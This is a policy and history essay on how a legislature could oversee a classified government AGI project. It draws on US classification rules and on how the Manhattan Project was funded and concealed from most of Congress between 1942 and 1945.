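# Democratic oversight of secret government AGI projects

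## What a secret national AGI project is, and what oversight would mean

A national AGI project is a program, directed or controlled by a government, that aims to build artificial general intelligence (AGI) before anyone else. AGI is AI that matches or exceeds people at nearly all intellectual work. In 2024 a commission that advises the US Congress called for a project modeled on the Manhattan Project, the American program that built the atomic bomb during the Second World War (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025, *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*). Several analysts expect that a government would classify much of the work. The practical question for a democracy is who outside the executive branch would know if the government built AGI in a classified program, and what they could do.

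Developers hope to reach AGI through frontier models, the most capable AI models at a given time. Training such a model takes huge amounts of data and computing power and produces a very large set of numbers, the model weights. Anyone who copies the weights can run the model without paying to train it. The risk of theft is one of the main reasons people give for involving the state. Hastings-Woodhouse cites a finding by the RAND Corporation, a research institute, that companies may need their own government's help to stop determined foreign governments from stealing weights.

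*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) lists several forms such a project could take: nationalization of the AI companies, an independent government project, or a partnership between the government and the companies. Hastings-Woodhouse describes a route that would leave the companies formally private. The Defense Production Act lets a president direct the supply of scarce materials and compel firms to accept defense contracts. A president who used it to take up the available computing power could in effect prevent frontier training anywhere else. She adds that it is disputed whether this is feasible, especially without approval from Congress or the courts. Still, it suggests that the government could take control through contracts, without a new agency or a vote.

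As of early December 2026, private companies build the frontier models, and the US government has announced no project to build AGI itself. The flagship program on the White House's official page for federal AI policy, *America's Super Intelligence Initiatives*, is the Genesis Mission, which uses AI to speed up scientific research.

An American official who speaks of a "super intelligence" program may mean any use of AI, because in September 2026 President Trump ordered the government to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" (White House, *Fact Sheet*, 2026). His science adviser got 60 days to draft a legal definition (Stanciuc, *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'*, 2026). The Genesis Mission, for example, consists of 278 research projects backed by more than $5 billion (Stan, *White House steers $5 billion toward AI research*, 2026). The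 "Super Intelligence Force" of October 2026 is a team of four people who coordinate Washington's AI efforts (Gulf News, *Trump unveils 'Super Intelligence Force' as US races ahead in AI*, 2026).

### How classification works

In the United States, the president sets most of the rules on classified information, mainly through Executive Order 13526, *Classified National Security Information* (White House, 2009). The order lets officials with written authority classify information if they can identify or describe the damage to national security that disclosure could reasonably be expected to cause. The level of classification depends on the expected damage: "damage" for Confidential, "serious damage" for Secret, and "exceptionally grave damage" for Top Secret. The information must also fall into one of eight categories. Several would easily cover an AGI project, including weapons systems, cryptology,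 and scientific or technological matters that relate to national security.

Under the order, officials may classify only information that the government owns, produces or controls, or that someone produces for it. If a company trains a model with its own money for its own customers, the weights are trade secrets, and officials cannot classify them just because they are dangerous. A private laboratory's work becomes open to classification once the laboratory joins a national project and trains models for the government. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) considers a broader scheme in which government agencies could classify sensitive AI research even when outsiders carry it out.

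A person needs three things to see classified information: an agency's finding that the person is eligible (usually called a security clearance), a signed nondisclosure agreement, and a "need-to-know". The White House order defines need-to-know as "a determination within the executive branch" that the person requires the information for a lawful and authorized government function. The executive branch therefore judges who needs to know about the programs it runs, even among people with clearances.

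Compartmentalization applies the same principle inside a project by giving each worker or official only the information their task requires. An engineer who keeps the chips cool might never learn what the model is for, and a researcher who tests it for dangerous behavior might never learn who intends to use it. This limits how much any one person can reveal to a spy, but also to an auditor. For the most sensitive work, a few senior officials can create a special access program, which restricts access more tightly than the classification level alone requires.

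The order bars officials from classifying information to hide lawbreaking, inefficiency or error, or to spare an agency embarrassment. If they have significant doubt about the need for secrecy, they are supposed to leave the information unclassified. But enforcement happens almost entirely inside the executive branch. People with authorized access may challenge a classification and appeal to a panel of officials, though the president can change the panel's decisions. Outsiders can request a declassification review, but in practice they must first suspect that the information exists.

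Whether Congress could rewrite these rules is partly a constitutional question. *The Protection of Classified Information*, by the Congressional Research Service, Congress's nonpartisan research staff, describes two strands in Supreme Court opinions. One traces the president's authority over classified information mainly to the Constitution rather than to Congress, which some readers take to mean that the authority is complete. The other suggests that Congress may also legislate on the subject. A statute that forced a president to disclose an AGI program would probably test the boundary between the president's authority and Congress's.

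### How a legislature controls a project

For an ordinary public project, a legislature can pass an authorizing law that states the project's purpose, approve its funding, hold hearings, and have auditors examine the results. Control over funding is the most important of these powers. The Congressional Research Service's *Congressional Oversight Manual* (2026) explains that the US Constitution allows no money to leave the Treasury without an appropriation made by law, and that Congress can use an appropriation to define the exact purpose of the spending, change the amount, or forbid some uses altogether. Most programs also come up for renewal every few years, which gives committees another chance to ask questions. The Government Accountability Office, which audits for Congress, and the inspectors general inside the agencies do much of the detailed investigation.

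Legislators still have to find out that something is wrong. The manual uses a distinction that the political scientists Mathew McCubbins and Thomas Schwartz made in 1984. In "police patrol" oversight, Congress examines a sample of what agencies do, on its own initiative. In "fire alarm" oversight, it relies on citizens, interest groups and the press to notice and raise problems. The manual's example of a fire alarm is from 2014, when CNN and an inspector general reported long waits for care at veterans' hospitals and the deaths of veterans who were on the waiting lists. Congress investigated and then passed legislation.

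Classification prevents most of the people who would otherwise alert legislators to problems from doing so. A secret AGI project would have no customers to complain, no reporters at its hearings and no outside scientists trying to reproduce its results. Inspectors general and the occasional whistleblower would remain, but legislators would have to find nearly all problems through their own routine monitoring, which requires staff.

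Each member of Congress may normally have no more than two personal staff with security clearances, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Protection of Classified Information by Congress* (2026). In the House, those staff may not have access to Sensitive Compartmented Information, a category with additional controls. Committee staff do not face the same limit. But when a representative outside the House intelligence committee asks to see its files, the committee may provide all of them, some of them, an oral briefing or nothing. It also decides whether the representative may bring a cleared aide or take notes, and it can restrict access at the executive's request. A member might therefore learn that a model had passed its safety tests but have nobody to ask whether the tests were any good.

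Contractors would have much of the expertise, so what they may tell Congress matters as well. In November 2026, Trump directed federal contractors to consult his administration about inquiries from Congress and to withhold communications that the White House considers privileged. Contractors that refuse risk losing their contracts (CBS News, *Trump's new executive order tells federal contractors to check with White House*, 2026). Presidents have long claimed some right to withhold papers. When the House investigated a military defeat of 1791, George Washington concluded that the executive should hand over whatever papers the public good would permit and refuse those that would injure the public, and he cooperated with that investigation. The Congressional Research Service treats the episode as the precedent both for complying with Congress by default and for sometimes refusing.

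### Authorization, notification and oversight

When people say that Congress "approved" or "knew about" a secret program, they can be describing very different situations. Authorization is a legislature's knowing decision to let a project exist and spend public money. Notification means telling some legislators that a program exists, without asking for their consent. Oversight is continuing scrutiny by people outside the project who have the information and power to change or stop it.

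This last definition is more demanding than the usual one. The Congressional Research Service defines oversight as review, monitoring and supervision, and a committee could do all of that for years without changing anything. The power to intervene matters more with AGI because some of the feared harms, such as a loss of human control over the system, might be irreversible.

A project can have one of these without the others. Congress may authorize a program with full knowledge of what it is and then neglect it. It may also fund a project under a heading that leaves most members unaware of what the money is for, in which case the project has funds but no authorization in the sense above. Notification is easy to overrate. In certain situations, US law lets the executive limit its notice of a covert operation to the "Gang of Eight", the party leaders of both chambers and the heads of the two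 intelligence committees. Notifying eight legislators is better than notifying none, but they cannot pass a law or cut a budget by themselves, and their objections are unlikely to get far if they may not explain them to their colleagues.

Hastings-Woodhouse proposes a different check on an AGI project, a board of technical experts with legal authority from Congress to approve or reject major decisions such as training a new model. The board could block decisions, which the Gang of Eight cannot do. But in her design it is part of the project's leadership, so legislators would still need their own way to find out whether it was doing its job.

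### What a government can keep secret

A government can hide some facts about a project and publish others, so it helps to take the possible secrets one at a time.

| Possible secret | What it covers in an AGI project | What outsiders cannot do without it |
|---|---|---|
| Existence | The fact that a project is under way | Object, or ask about anything else |
| Purpose | Whether the aim is AGI or something narrower | Tell what the money is buying |
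| Budget | The total and its main parts | Judge the scale, or compare other uses of the money |
| Rules of use | Who may use the system, for what and against whom | Judge the danger to rights and to political freedom |
| Methods | Training techniques, safety tests, security measures | Check technical claims independently |
| Model weights | The trained model itself | Run the model and examine it directly |

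A government can disclose some facts about its secret work and withhold others, as American intelligence spending shows. Everyone knows that the agencies exist and roughly what they are for. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Senate Report 119-51*, which has a classified annex, says the Director of National Intelligence publicly disclosed a total request of $81.9 billion for fiscal year 2026. What the money buys is mostly secret. The House Permanent Select Committee on Intelligence's *Explanatory Statement to accompany the Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026* says that classification kept legislators from disclosing many details of their decisions on funding and policy direction.

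An AGI project could likewise be acknowledged, meaning that its existence and general purpose are public but its details are classified. The case for secrecy is strongest for the model's weights and for any methods that would let a rival repeat the work. It is much weaker for the rules of use. A foreign intelligence service would gain little from learning that officials may not use the system to monitor domestic political opponents, but citizens would have good reason to want to know whether such a rule existed.

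The distinction is not perfectly clear. Publishing a very large budget would reveal the project's ambition, and publishing some rules of use, such as the conditions for launching a cyberattack, could help an adversary. Safety is a harder problem because nobody can judge whether a model is safe without learning something about how its developers trained and tested it. Even an acknowledged project would therefore need to give some outsiders access to its methods.

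### Five questions for comparing secret projects

Secret projects differ widely in size and aim, and officials tend to describe all of them as properly supervised. Five questions help compare them.

1. Did the legislature vote knowing what it was paying for? The members who cast the votes need not have understood the engineering, but they should have been able to say what the project was meant to produce.
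2. Did anyone outside the executive know enough to judge? Knowing a code name and a total cost would not qualify. Knowing the purpose, the main risks and the rules of use might.
3. Could they consult staff and experts? Few legislators can assess a frontier model alone, and an expert who works for the project has an interest in the answer.
4. Could they change or stop the project? This requires a usable power, such as a vote on next year's money, and enough time to use it before the important decisions are final.
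5. When did the government tell the public? Under the White House order of 2009, officials who cannot fix an earlier date for declassification normally set one 10 years ahead, and they may choose up to 25 years if they think the information is sensitive enough. An AGI project that took only a few years would be over before either date.

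## 1942–1945: how Congress paid for the atomic bomb without knowing it

The Manhattan Project, the model for the 2024 commission's proposal, had cost about $2.2 billion by the end of the Second World War, according to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*. Congress approved the money, but very few of its members knew that the government was building an atomic bomb, and those who asked about the project learned very little.

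### The first money, 1941–1943

President Franklin Roosevelt made the early decisions without Congress. In October 1941 he asked Vannevar Bush, the engineer who ran the government's wartime research office, to find out what a bomb would cost. Roosevelt indicated that he would find the money, according to the National Constitution Center's *On this day, FDR approves funding the Manhattan Project* (2018). Five men, all in the executive branch, controlled broad policy, according to a history published by OSTI, the Energy Department's technical information office: Bush, the chemist James Conant, Vice President Henry Wallace, Secretary of War Henry Stimson and the Army's chief of staff, George Marshall.

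The early cost estimates for the bomb were small enough to be easily overlooked in a wartime budget. In December 1941, at a meeting attended by a Budget Bureau official, the planners expected to need $4 million to $5 million, according to Smyth's *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes*, the account that the government released in August 1945. In 1942, when the Army Corps of Engineers took over construction, the estimate was still below $100 million. General Leslie Groves, who commanded the project, later wrote that this was less than the Army's construction program spent in a normal week. Isegoria's blog post *It was much less than our total over-all spending in a normal week* reproduces the passage from his memoir.

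In December 1942, Bush's *Present Status and Future Program* recommended that the president include at least $315 million for the project in his estimates to Congress early the next year. According to Atomic Archive, Roosevelt approved full-scale plants on December 28, based on a plan that itemized about half a billion dollars. No one explained the project's purpose to the leaders of Congress for another 14 months.

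The War Department could wait that long because Congress funded the wartime Army in large sums under broad headings, and the department decided what to buy within each. The atomic project drew on an engineering account and on "Expediting Production", a fund supervised by Robert Patterson, the under secretary of war. Groves did not intend to tell legislators more than this arrangement required. According to the National Counterintelligence Center's *Security and the Manhattan Project*, he applied compartmentalization to everyone, including members of Congress, and nobody was to have access solely because of an official position.

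### Stimson turns away the Truman committee

Harry Truman, then a senator from Missouri, chaired a committee that investigated waste and profiteering in war production. In 1943 the committee came across a large plant near Pasco, Washington, and Truman asked its managers to testify. The plant was part of Hanford, where the Army planned to make plutonium for bombs.

Stimson telephoned Truman on June 17 and told him that the plant belonged to "a very important secret development". Truman stopped him and said that if Stimson thought the plant was all right, "that's all I need to know". Both quotations come from *FDR's secretary of war stifles Truman's inquiry into suspicious defense plant* (HISTORY.com Editors, 2009). According to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, Truman instead went to Stimson after noticing millions of dollars going to something labeled "Expediting Production",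 and Stimson revealed nothing. In both accounts, Truman did not learn what the project was for.

Truman's committee was better placed than any other body in Congress to examine the project, because its job was to investigate war plants and it had found the one at Pasco. It held back because Truman accepted a cabinet member's word, without asking for a private briefing or for someone else to check. The committee also decided at one point to visit Pasco, but the War Department refused. Truman learned what the plant was for only in April 1945, when Roosevelt died and he became president after almost three months as vice president.

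### The briefings of 1944

By early 1944 the project's leaders expected to need at least $600 million for the next fiscal year. They concluded they would have to tell some members of Congress, and Roosevelt directed Stimson, Bush and Marshall to brief the leaders of both parties.

On February 18 the three men went to the office of Sam Rayburn, the Speaker of the House, where the majority leader, John McCormack, and the minority leader, Joseph Martin, joined them. Stimson outlined the project's history and costs, Bush explained the science and the likely power of the weapon, and Marshall described its place in Allied strategy. The congressmen pledged their full support and promised to find a way to handle the money in committee without revealing its purpose.

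In June Stimson and Bush repeated the briefing for four senators. Two were the party leaders, Alben Barkley and Wallace White. The others, Elmer Thomas and Styles Bridges, were the senior members of the military appropriations subcommittee. Marshall was out of town, so the War Department's budget officer, General George Richards, took his place.

Congress then approved about $800 million under the heading "Expediting Production", according to the reporter Catie Edmondson, who discusses her research in Statecraft's *How to Hide the Manhattan Project*. The committee report justified the heading in general terms about modern equipment for the armed forces. Edmondson read the floor debates in both chambers and found nobody who questioned the heading. One senator objected to a different provision that he thought was unrelated to military spending.

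Statecraft's introduction says eight legislators knew about the bomb, and Edmondson says "seven or eight". Seven is the better figure, because the National Counterintelligence Center names three members of the House and four senators at two separate meetings. That was a little over 1% of the 531 seats in Congress.

Edmondson's account calls for some caution. *How Not To Do History, by The New York Times* (Lawyers, Guns & Money, 2024) quotes the historian Barton Bernstein, who found errors in her newspaper article on the subject and wrote that most of her findings had long been known. This section relies on her work for the $800 million figure and the description of the floor debates, but not for the two briefings.

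She also reports the journalist Tim Weiner's view that the 1944 item was the first "black budget", meaning public money for classified programs that is hidden or disguised in the government's published accounts. On this view, the government used the method once for a single purpose and then, during the Cold War, for many activities under many headings. Secret spending is much older. In 1790 Congress gave President Washington a fund for dealings with foreign countries and allowed him to keep some of the details to himself. But the members who voted for that fund knew they were allowing secret payments, while most members in 1944 had no reason to think that the bill contained a secret of this size.

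### What Patterson told Congress in February 1945

The quiet debates give a misleading impression of how members felt. On February 25, 1945, Patterson wrote to Stimson that getting money for the project while keeping it secret had been "a constant problem". In this letter, the War Department's *Memorandum for the Secretary of War* (1945), he is unusually frank about how officials handled Congress.

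More than seven legislators knew something about the project. When the War Department asked for new appropriations, Patterson and Marshall spoke about the project "in a general way" to the House subcommittee on military appropriations, in closed sessions and off the record, and said it was the reason for the large requests. The subcommittee's members therefore knew that there was an expensive secret project, but apparently not what it was.

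The project employed about 120,000 people, and other members had heard stories from constituents of great waste and expensive housing. Patterson reported "growing restlessness and impatience" among members over the cost and the lack of official information about the project's nature.

Two weeks earlier he and Richards had appeared before the House subcommittee on deficiencies, which dealt with requests for extra money. "Expediting Production" was running short, and they wanted permission to move funds into it from other War Department accounts. In closed session they said the money was for the Manhattan District, the project's official name. They described it as a most secret undertaking, begun at the president's direction and most important to winning the war. When questioned, they disclosed that it had already cost $1.2 billion. They declined to answer several other questions, and the subcommittee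 did not object to the request.

The $1.2 billion was more than twelve times what the Army had expected to spend in 1942. A legislator who knew both numbers might have asked what had gone wrong, or whether the later estimates were any better, but the subcommittee probably had only the total.

Albert Engel, a Michigan Republican on the military appropriations subcommittee, was harder to satisfy. He often visited military sites at his own expense to look for waste. About a year earlier, Patterson had talked him out of a trip to the atomic project. On February 24, Patterson and Groves met him in the office of another Republican, John Taber, with Richard Wigglesworth also present. Engel had written to Stimson about the project, and Patterson told him it was indiscreet to dictate such a letter to a stenographer.

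Patterson then told the congressmen they could trust the project because Bush and other highly qualified people backed it, some of the country's most capable companies were doing the work, and Groves spent all his time on it. He added that he did not know the nature of the project himself. Either he was asking Congress for money without being able to explain what it would buy, or he was misleading the people whose votes he needed.

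Engel replied that as a member of the Appropriations Committee he had a duty to ask why the War Department was spending public money, and that he would demand an investigation unless he learned more. Taber and Wigglesworth, who were friendlier, suggested showing Engel roughly how much had gone on land, roads, housing and industrial facilities. Patterson thought this would satisfy Engel "for the time being". He recommended it to Stimson and wanted a decision by Tuesday night, because the House was due to debate the subcommittee's report on Wednesday.

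Engel could use such a breakdown to check whether the Army had paid too much for roads, but not to judge whether the plants were worth building. Patterson also suggested that the leaders of Congress choose two senators and two representatives, all of "outstanding discretion and reliability", to tour the two main sites.

### Engel gets to Oak Ridge

Stimson and Taber then persuaded Engel to drop his objections on the House floor, in exchange for a promise that he could visit some of the project's outside installations. In the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *General Leslie Groves's Interview*, recorded in 1965, Groves says Engel threatened to make a speech about the "terrific waste" unless he could see Oak Ridge, the uranium site in Tennessee. Groves spent much of an afternoon in Stimson's office working on a letter in response, and said it "worked beautifully".

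Groves and Stimson went to Oak Ridge on April 10 to prepare for what one of them called "future trouble with Congressmen". Roosevelt's death two days later delayed the congressional tour, but Truman approved it, and in May five members of the House Appropriations Committee spent two days at the site. The five, whom Rayburn had helped to choose, were Engel, Taber, George Mahon, Buell Snyder and the committee's chairman, Clarence Cannon.

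Groves and his district engineer showed them around. The National Counterintelligence Center reports that the five came back convinced the money had been well spent and ready to support the next budget. Groves later wrote that they asked whether he needed more. Edmondson warns against accepting all of Groves's recollections uncritically, and she could find no record of Engel's own impressions. No senators made a comparable visit until after Japan's surrender, when a group toured Hanford.

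The tour was a real concession, since it let the people who controlled the project's funding see the factories. But the project's commander guided them, and they had no independent expert with them. In two days at Oak Ridge, they could confirm that enormous plants existed and looked well run, but they could not learn whether the bomb would work or how the president meant to use it.

### What the Constitution required

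The Constitution's rule on appropriations also requires the government to publish "a regular Statement and Account" of its receipts and spending "from time to time".

The War Department could argue that it had obeyed the first half. Congress had appropriated money for expediting production, and a bomb is a munition. The engineering account was a less obvious source for nuclear research, although engineers do build plants. A statute from 1809 requires departments to spend an appropriation only on the purpose Congress set, but broad wartime headings left a lot of room for interpretation.

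The Constitution's accounts requirement does not specify how detailed an account must be or how soon it must be published. During the war, the War Department's spending appeared under general headings, which officials had chosen to keep the public from seeing what its money bought. Truman announced the total, $2 billion, on August 6, 1945. The government complied if a late and general account is enough, but its wartime accounts fell short if they had to let the public see what the money bought.

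The arrangement probably met the wording of the appropriations clause, and perhaps that of the accounts clause. It did not serve their purpose, which is to let Congress decide what public money buys and let citizens judge the decision. The consent of seven leaders does not solve this problem, because the Constitution gives power over spending to Congress as a whole. Senator Thomas evidently expected questions about the secrecy. In a letter listed in the University of Oklahoma's archive catalogue, he asked Groves for a statement to help explain how the project could use so much money without Congress's knowledge.

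### The defense

The officials had serious reasons for keeping most of Congress uninformed. The country was fighting a total war, and an open debate would have told Germany and Japan what the Americans were attempting. Telling all 531 members in private would hardly have been safer. Even the group of seven seems to have leaked. Rayburn later told a historian that he once found one of the informed congressmen talking to a reporter and looking guilty. Rayburn told the reporter that a good American would not write about it, and the reporter kept quiet.

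Fear of a German bomb made the work seem urgent, though the evidence was thin. In early 1942 Bush wrote that they might be in a race but that he had "no indication of the status of the enemy program" (*Bush's Letter to Roosevelt*). He had taken no definite steps to find out. The German effort had foundered by mid-1942, but the Americans learned this only late in the war, according to Atomic Archive. They can't fairly be blamed for not knowing it at the time. Still, the German program had been failing for well over a year when Stimson briefed the House leaders, and nobody outside the executive could press him on the strength of the evidence.

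By the spring of 1945 the justification had shifted to ending the war sooner. Groves (1945) argued in *Memorandum by General Leslie R. Groves, to Secretary of War Stimson* that the bomb should be decisive and save American lives. Germany surrendered in May, and the project continued without a new decision by Congress.

The leaders' consent is probably the strongest argument in defense of this arrangement. Rayburn, Barkley and the others had won elections, came from both parties and could have made the appropriation very difficult. Most members were used to wartime restrictions and accepted their leaders' assurance that the money was essential. According to the blog PostModernConservative, the political scientist Philip Wallach goes further in his book *Why Congress* (2023) and counts Congress's keeping of the secret among its finest moments.

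This defense has some merit, but the leaders consented late. Roosevelt had approved the plants in 1942, so by February 1944 a refusal would have meant abandoning factories that the Army was already building. The defense also explains why the group was small better than it explains why the group had no independent help. Congress could have given two or three members a continuing role and their own scientist while barely increasing the number of people who knew.

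### The five questions

1. **Did the legislature vote knowing what it was paying for?** No. Seven members knew that the money was for a bomb. Some members of the House appropriations subcommittees knew that it was for a secret project, and the rest had a heading that could have meant almost any kind of war production. Congress appropriated the money without authorizing the project.

2. **Did anyone outside the executive know enough to judge?** The seven leaders knew the purpose, the estimated cost and the likely power of the weapon, which is more than many later notifications have offered. They had no part in deciding how to use it. In May and June 1945 that subject went to the Interim Committee, which advised Stimson and the president. Atomic Archive lists officials and scientists as its members, and the committee also consulted executives from four industrial companies. No sitting member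 of Congress belonged to it. One can reply that Congress had already declared war and does not normally choose the weapons. Garamendi (2026), in *How Congress Can Stop Worrying and Learn to Govern the Bomb*, takes a broader view. Garamendi, a member of the House, argues that Congress's constitutional role in war and peace gives it a responsibility for policy on both acquiring and using nuclear weapons.

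3. **Could they consult staff and experts?** No. One of the senators got a telephone call an hour before the briefing, with instructions not to tell even his staff where he was going. Thomas wrote in his memoir that he had never heard of fission before that day, and Rayburn had never heard of Bush. The only people who could explain the science to them were asking for the money.

4. **Could they change or stop the project?** In law they could, by refusing the money. In practice Engel got results by threatening to talk about the project in public, and what he got was access. There is no sign that any legislator altered the project's aims, methods or schedule. When the five congressmen toured Oak Ridge, the first atomic test was about two months away.

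5. **When did the government tell the public?** It did so on August 6, 1945, after it had dropped the bomb on Hiroshima. Groves testified before the Senate Special Committee on Atomic Energy (1945) on November 28. That committee had a scientific adviser of its own, the physicist Edward Condon. He had left the Los Alamos laboratory after about a month because he could not accept its secrecy rules.

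## 1942–1950: what secrecy gained and cost the Manhattan Project

The officials who hid the atomic bomb from most of Congress also tried to hide it from Germany, Japan, the Soviet Union and the American public. Their success varied widely.

| Group | What it knew before Hiroshima | Why officials wanted secrecy |
|---|---|---|
| Germany | Almost nothing | To avoid helping a rival program |
| Japan | No warning of a new kind of weapon | Surprise |
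| Soviet Union | A great deal, including how to make plutonium and use it in a bomb | To keep an American lead |
| Congress | Seven leaders knew the purpose | To prevent leaks and awkward questions |
| American public | Nothing official | To prevent leaks |

The case for keeping Congress and the public uninformed is stronger if secrecy worked abroad.

### Germany

After Germany's defeat, the British held ten of its nuclear scientists at Farm Hall, an English country house, and recorded their conversations. Several at first refused to believe the news of Hiroshima. Werner Heisenberg, the best known, suggested that some American "dilettante" had bluffed.

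Wellerstein (2013) argues in *What did the Nazis know about the Manhattan Project?* that German intelligence knew very little, based on the transcripts and an FBI memo. The memo, from February 1945, lists questions Germany had sent to an agent in the United States whom the FBI secretly controlled. One was where the Americans made heavy water, which some reactors need. By then the Americans had built enormous reactors at Hanford that used graphite instead.

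Secrecy deserves only part of the credit for keeping the project from Germany. German scientists assumed they were ahead and made little effort to check, and Allied agents had thoroughly penetrated Germany's spy networks. There were clues to find, since silence in the journals gave the secret away to the Soviets. The Soviet physicist Georgii Flerov realized in 1942 that the Americans must have a nuclear program, because nobody was publishing on the subject or citing his own paper. The philosopher Toby Ord dates the Soviet discovery to 1940 in *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb* (2022). The chemist Irving Langmuir told the Senate in 1945 that excessive secrecy should have tipped off the Russians, according to Time.

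Secrecy may have done Germany more harm before the Manhattan Project began than during it. Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933, persuaded Enrico Fermi not to publish his finding that graphite would work in a reactor. The Germans had measured graphite wrongly and rejected it, so they depended on heavy water from a Norwegian plant that the Allies repeatedly sabotaged. Ord thinks Szilard's intervention probably forced them to rely on heavy water. But he notes that Soviet scientists published accurate measurements in an American journal in 1940, which the Germans apparently missed.

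### Leaks and Soviet spies

The Army's official history of the project counts more than 1,500 cases in which classified information reached unauthorized people, along with about 100 suspected cases of espionage. Most of the leaks seem to have been accidental, according to *WWII Atomic Bomb Project Had More Than 1,500 “Leaks”* (Aftergood, 2014). In 1943 investigators looked into several Protestant ministers in the South who had preached about the energy in uranium 235. They traced the sermons to a harmless pamphlet from a Bible college in Chicago.

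The total is hard to interpret because it could reflect either constant leaks or unusually thorough investigators, and it excludes the leaks they missed. According to the official history in 1944, prompt action had "prevented the passing of any substantial amount of Project information" (Aftergood (2014), in *“Ingenuity” Could Not Prevent Atom Bomb Espionage*). That year Igor Kurchatov, who ran the Soviet program, noted that his latest batch of spy documents came to about 3,000 pages.

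The first big leak came from London in September 1941, when John Cairncross, a British minister's private secretary, sent the Soviets a summary of Britain's report on whether a bomb was feasible. Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist, joined the British program that year and arrived at Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the bomb, in 1944. He gave the Soviets detailed information about the plutonium implosion bomb, in which explosives squeeze a ball of plutonium until a chain reaction starts. Ord thinks Fuchs may also have been the source who told the Soviets in March 1943 that reactors could make plutonium for a bomb.

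Theodore Hall, the youngest scientist at Los Alamos, spied independently of Fuchs, and neither knew about the other. Hall's material supplemented and confirmed what Fuchs supplied, according to the Department of Energy's *Scientists and Security*. David Greenglass, a machinist at Los Alamos, described the explosive charges that focused the blast inward and the device at the center that started the chain reaction.

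Better screening might have caught some of the Soviet spies, but Groves had needed scarce experts quickly. In November 1946 he told David Lilienthal, head of the new civilian Atomic Energy Commission, that he had cleared some people despite "considerable doubt" about their loyalty, either because they had vital knowledge or because there had been no time for a full investigation. Wellerstein (2012), in *The “Doubts” of General Groves (1946)*, guesses that he meant people such as Szilard and the physicist Philip Morrison. If Wellerstein is right, Groves's suspicions were a poor guide to who was spying, since neither man is on Ord's list of key Soviet spies.

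*Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance* charges that the project's leaders gave avoiding political oversight at home priority over stopping spies. They did put great effort into handling inquisitive members of Congress. But they also censored mail, monitored telephone calls and had agents work undercover for months, so it is hard to show which aim had priority.

### How much time the spies saved

The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb on August 29, 1949. According to MiGFlug's *The Spy Who Gave Stalin the Bomb*, a popular account on an aviation website, the CIA had just given mid-1953 as the most probable date. Some scientists outside the government had been much more accurate. In December 1945, a conference in Denver whose participants included the physicist Arthur Compton predicted that other nations could build a bomb in three to five years, no matter how secretive the United States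 was.

By most estimates, espionage saved the Soviets one to two years. In November 1950, Gordon Dean, the chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, gave that range for Fuchs alone, according to the newspaper report *Great Help Given Russia by British Spy*. Ord gives the same range for all the spies together, and a 1994 report by the Federation of American Scientists cites estimates of about two years. The figure has barely changed as historians have learned about more spies, so some of the later estimates may simply repeat earlier ones.

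The disagreement is about what held the Soviets back. The historian Richard Rhodes, whom Ord cites, favors the estimate that spying saved them two years, mainly because spies told them about plutonium in March 1943. Otherwise they would have learned of it in August 1945, when the US government published the Smyth report. But in 1943 the Soviet program had only about 20 scientists, so it could not take full advantage of an early start.

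The Soviet project was also short of uranium. Kurchatov said that ore captured in Germany sped up the first plutonium reactor by about a year. If ore was the main constraint, Soviet physicists might have solved some of the scientific problems themselves while they waited for it, in which case the spies saved less time than the volume of stolen documents suggests.

The Americans also gave away important information themselves. Hiroshima proved that a bomb was possible, and the Soviets expanded their program immediately afterward. Then the Smyth report described much of the method. Groves had commissioned it to draw a clear line between what scientists could discuss and what they had to keep secret. The report's first version accidentally mentioned reactor poisoning, a problem that can shut a reactor down. The editors removed the mention from the next version, and Soviet readers who compared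 the two learned that the problem mattered.

Taken at face value, the estimates imply that without successful spying the American monopoly would have lasted until 1950 or 1951, a real but temporary gain. Fuchs, who had attended a 1946 conference on the hydrogen bomb at Los Alamos, confessed in January 1950. Four days later, President Truman ordered work on the weapon to continue. According to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2025), it is unclear whether the confession affected that order, but the case definitely influenced a second one. Lilienthal's commission had been trying to fundamentally rethink nuclear secrecy, and Wellerstein says that the Soviet test, the hydrogen bomb debate and the Fuchs case did the most to defeat the attempt.

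### Did compartmentalization slow the work?

Groves thought that compartmentalization protected secrets and also saved time, because people who knew only their own task would concentrate on it. *Groves and the Scientists* (Goldberg, 1995) says that he saw the scientists' work as crucial but as only one of the project's many components. He also left a way around compartmentalization. At a hearing in 1954, he said that anyone who expected even a day's delay to the project had orders to telephone him directly.

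Szilard told a Senate committee in December 1945 that compartmentalization had delayed the bomb by at least 18 months. His "best guess" was that the bomb would otherwise have been ready in about the spring of 1944. He said that scientists who worked on separate parts could not combine what they knew. In his account, the Americans should have realized by the fall of 1940 that they could produce enough uranium 235 for a bomb, but they learned it from British scientists in the middle of 1941.

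This example only weakly supports his figure, because the gap was less than a year and came before Groves took over in September 1942. Ord blames much of the early delay on a badly run committee with little money. Its chairman, Lyman Briggs, filed away the British report without showing it to the American scientists. The people who could have used the report did not see it, which supports a narrower version of Szilard's complaint but is little evidence about the effect of Groves's rules.

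Szilard was not a neutral witness. He had campaigned for secrecy toward outsiders in 1939 and 1940, but he objected to barriers between colleagues. According to the Department of Energy, Groves regarded him as troublesome at best and possibly an enemy agent.

Los Alamos offers better evidence that open discussion helped. Its director, J. Robert Oppenheimer, let people see documents that would make their work more effective, and the laboratory held a weekly colloquium on technical problems. Groves complained that people there talked too much about the whole project. Oppenheimer replied that the meetings were good for morale, and the two men agreed to admit scientists but not technicians. Groves still banned discussion of production schedules and of engineering details from some other sites, although Los Alamos needed that information.

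Los Alamos had working bombs in less than three years, so its openness was at least compatible with great speed. But it also had extraordinary scientists and almost unlimited money, and there was no similar laboratory with stricter rules to compare it with. The evidence on speed is much weaker than the evidence on spying, and the 18-month figure is best treated as one critic's guess.

Openness weakened security, since Fuchs and Hall were scientists and could attend the colloquium. But stricter rules would not have stopped every leak. Greenglass, a machinist, could describe the explosive charges because he worked on them.

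### After the German threat had gone

Many scientists had joined the project because they feared Germany would get the bomb first. The German effort had stalled in 1942, but the Americans had no firm evidence of this until November 1944. That month, Samuel Goudsmit, the scientific head of an intelligence mission in Europe, concluded that Germany had no bomb and would not have one soon, according to the Nuclear Museum's *The Race for the Bomb*.

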